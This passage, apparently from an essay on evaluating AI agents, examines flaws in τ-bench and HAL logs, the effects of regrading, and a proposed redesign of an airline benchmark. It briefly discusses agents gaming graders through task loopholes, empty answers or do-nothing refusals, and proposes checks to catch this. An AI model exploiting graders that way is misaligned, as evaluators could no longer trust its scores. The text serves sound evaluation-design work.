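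Log review depends on accurate logs. To grade an airline task, τ-bench replays the correct actions in the same environment that the agent used, and HAL saved those actions as if the agent had taken them. Liu found these replayed actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contained the complete correct sequence. Anyone relying on those records would credit the agent with work it didn't do. Liu recommends labelling every action with its source.

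He also wants leaderboards to publish the share of episodes that reached the grader. "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers about HAL's general scaffold immediately. Every score should name the version of the grading program too, because regrading old runs can change the ranking even if nobody reruns an agent. Liu regraded saved runs from three sections of τ²-bench:

| Section | What changed | Effect on old runs | Warning to readers |
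|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrections to the grader | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions changed order, and one model rose from ninth to a tie for fifth | Yes |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 results flipped, and scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points | Listed, but with no warning about comparisons |
| Telecom | The program misread which kind of agent had produced four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points | None about the scores |

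The banking change was a correct repair, but it still altered the ranking. A table of scores before and after the telecom change would have exposed it as a mistake, even though the percentages it produced looked ordinary. Liu also suggests that the program stop if too many replayed tool calls give different results from the original run.

Each of these checks takes a few lines of code, so there is little reason not to adopt them. Liu's evidence comes from only two leaderboards, and he calculated the figures after the fact, so it isn't clear how many errors the checks would catch elsewhere. They also can't detect a bad scoring rule, such as one that gives points for empty answers.

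### An airline benchmark redesigned

Suppose a developer claims that G, a general agent, can handle customer service for businesses it has never encountered, given only their policies and tools. The only evidence is its score on 50 public airline tasks. S is a specialized agent built for airlines. Evaluators want to know how far G trails S on airline work and how well G does elsewhere. They could turn the benchmark into the following test:

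| Material | Who can see it beforehand | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The original 50 airline tasks, with errors corrected | Everyone | Practice, and checking that both agents connect properly |
| 200 new airline tasks with new customers and altered fare rules | Only the evaluators | Comparing G with S on S's own kind of work |
| The same 200 tasks with different tool names and message formats | Only the evaluators | Finding out whether either agent depends on the format |
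| 400 tasks from 20 other kinds of business | Only the evaluators | Testing the claim about unfamiliar businesses |

The evaluators publish a list of 100 kinds of business and secretly draw 20 of them, as Bellemare and colleagues drew their games from a list. Both developers submit one final version of their agent before the test begins, so neither can enter 27 versions and keep the best.

Twenty businesses is a compromise between breadth and precision. If G's true score varies by 20 points between businesses and averages about 50%, the standard error of its overall average is about 5 points. It would be 9 points with five businesses and 80 tasks in each, and 3 points with 100 businesses and four tasks in each, but for 100 businesses the evaluators would need to build 100 databases, sets of tools and graders. In the 20-business design, the score for any single business has a standard error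 of 11 points, so the evaluators shouldn't rank the agents business by business.

Both agents receive the same policy, tool descriptions, simulated customer, language model and spending limit. The instructions contain the company's rules but none of the rules that only the old reference agent needed. Each agent can use its own control loop, memory and way of calling tools. If an agent stops without formally ending the conversation, the evaluation harness ends it and sends the result to the grader. Developers first check their adapters on the public tasks. In a separate run, each agent uses the model and settings its developer recommends.

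Before the test, two people solve every task independently, and the evaluators drop or rewrite any task on which the two solvers disagree. This should catch loopholes like the cabin upgrade. The grader uses its own copy of the database, which the agent cannot access. It checks the final records, required messages and any required steps, such as asking the customer to confirm.

An agent that does nothing can pass a task that calls for a refusal. A quarter of the tasks therefore pair two very similar requests in separate conversations, one that the policy forbids and one that it allows. The agent earns the point only if it handles both correctly. The evaluators also run an agent that does nothing, one that always refuses and one that looks for exploits. If any of these agents scores well above zero, the evaluators fix the grader before testing G and S.

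Testing the two agents takes 7,500 runs, with three attempts per conversation in the main test and one in the separate run. HAL's runs cost about $1.84 each on average, though double counting may have inflated that figure. At that price, the runs would cost about $14,000 in total. Building 20 businesses would probably cost much more.

Suppose these are the results, in percentages:

| Test | S | G |
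|---|---|---|
| New airline tasks | 70 | 64 |
| Same tasks in a different format | 61 | 63 |
| Twenty other businesses | 35 | 58 |

S's six-point lead on airline tasks could be luck, since its standard error is up to 4.7 points. The new format lowers S's score by nine points and G's by only one, which suggests that S relies on the old format, but 200 tasks are too few to be sure. G's 23-point lead in other businesses is much clearer, with a standard error of about 4.5 points if the agents' scores rise and fall together across businesses about as much as benchmark scores do.

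The evaluators could conclude that G is the better choice outside airlines. But its average there is probably between 48% and 68%, which doesn't support the claim that it can handle the work by itself. They would need to give experienced staff some of the same tasks to judge how far short it falls.

Evaluators should report the error margins, the share of episodes graded, the version of the grader, the cost, and the results with each developer's own settings alongside the scores. After the round ends, they should publish the tasks and logs, with each line labeled as coming from the agent, the customer or the grader. If they regrade later, they should also publish a table of old and new scores.

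### Designs and failures

In the table below, E means someone has measured the effect, in an experiment or by rechecking real runs. A means the case for the effect rests on argument, and a dash means the design does little about the problem. Many of the E entries come from image classifiers, language models without tools or game-playing agents, so they are weaker evidence about today's general agents.

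| Design | Memorized tasks | Shortcuts in a shared format | Poor results on other kinds of task | Grader errors and exploits | Unequal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout matched to the claim | E | A, if the held-out tasks use another format | E | – | – |
| Secret tasks with few submissions | E | – | – | A, because attackers know less | A, because nobody gets extra tries |
| Regularly replaced tasks | E | – | – | – | – |
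| Generated environments | E | A, if the generator varies the format | – | – | – |
| Changed protocols | E for memorized moves; can miss stored answers | E | – | – | – |
| Agent-neutral interface | – | – | – | – | A |
| Review of run logs | E | – | – | E | A |
| Published checks on the grader | – | – | – | E for skipped or changed grading; – for a bad scoring rule | E for unequal grading |
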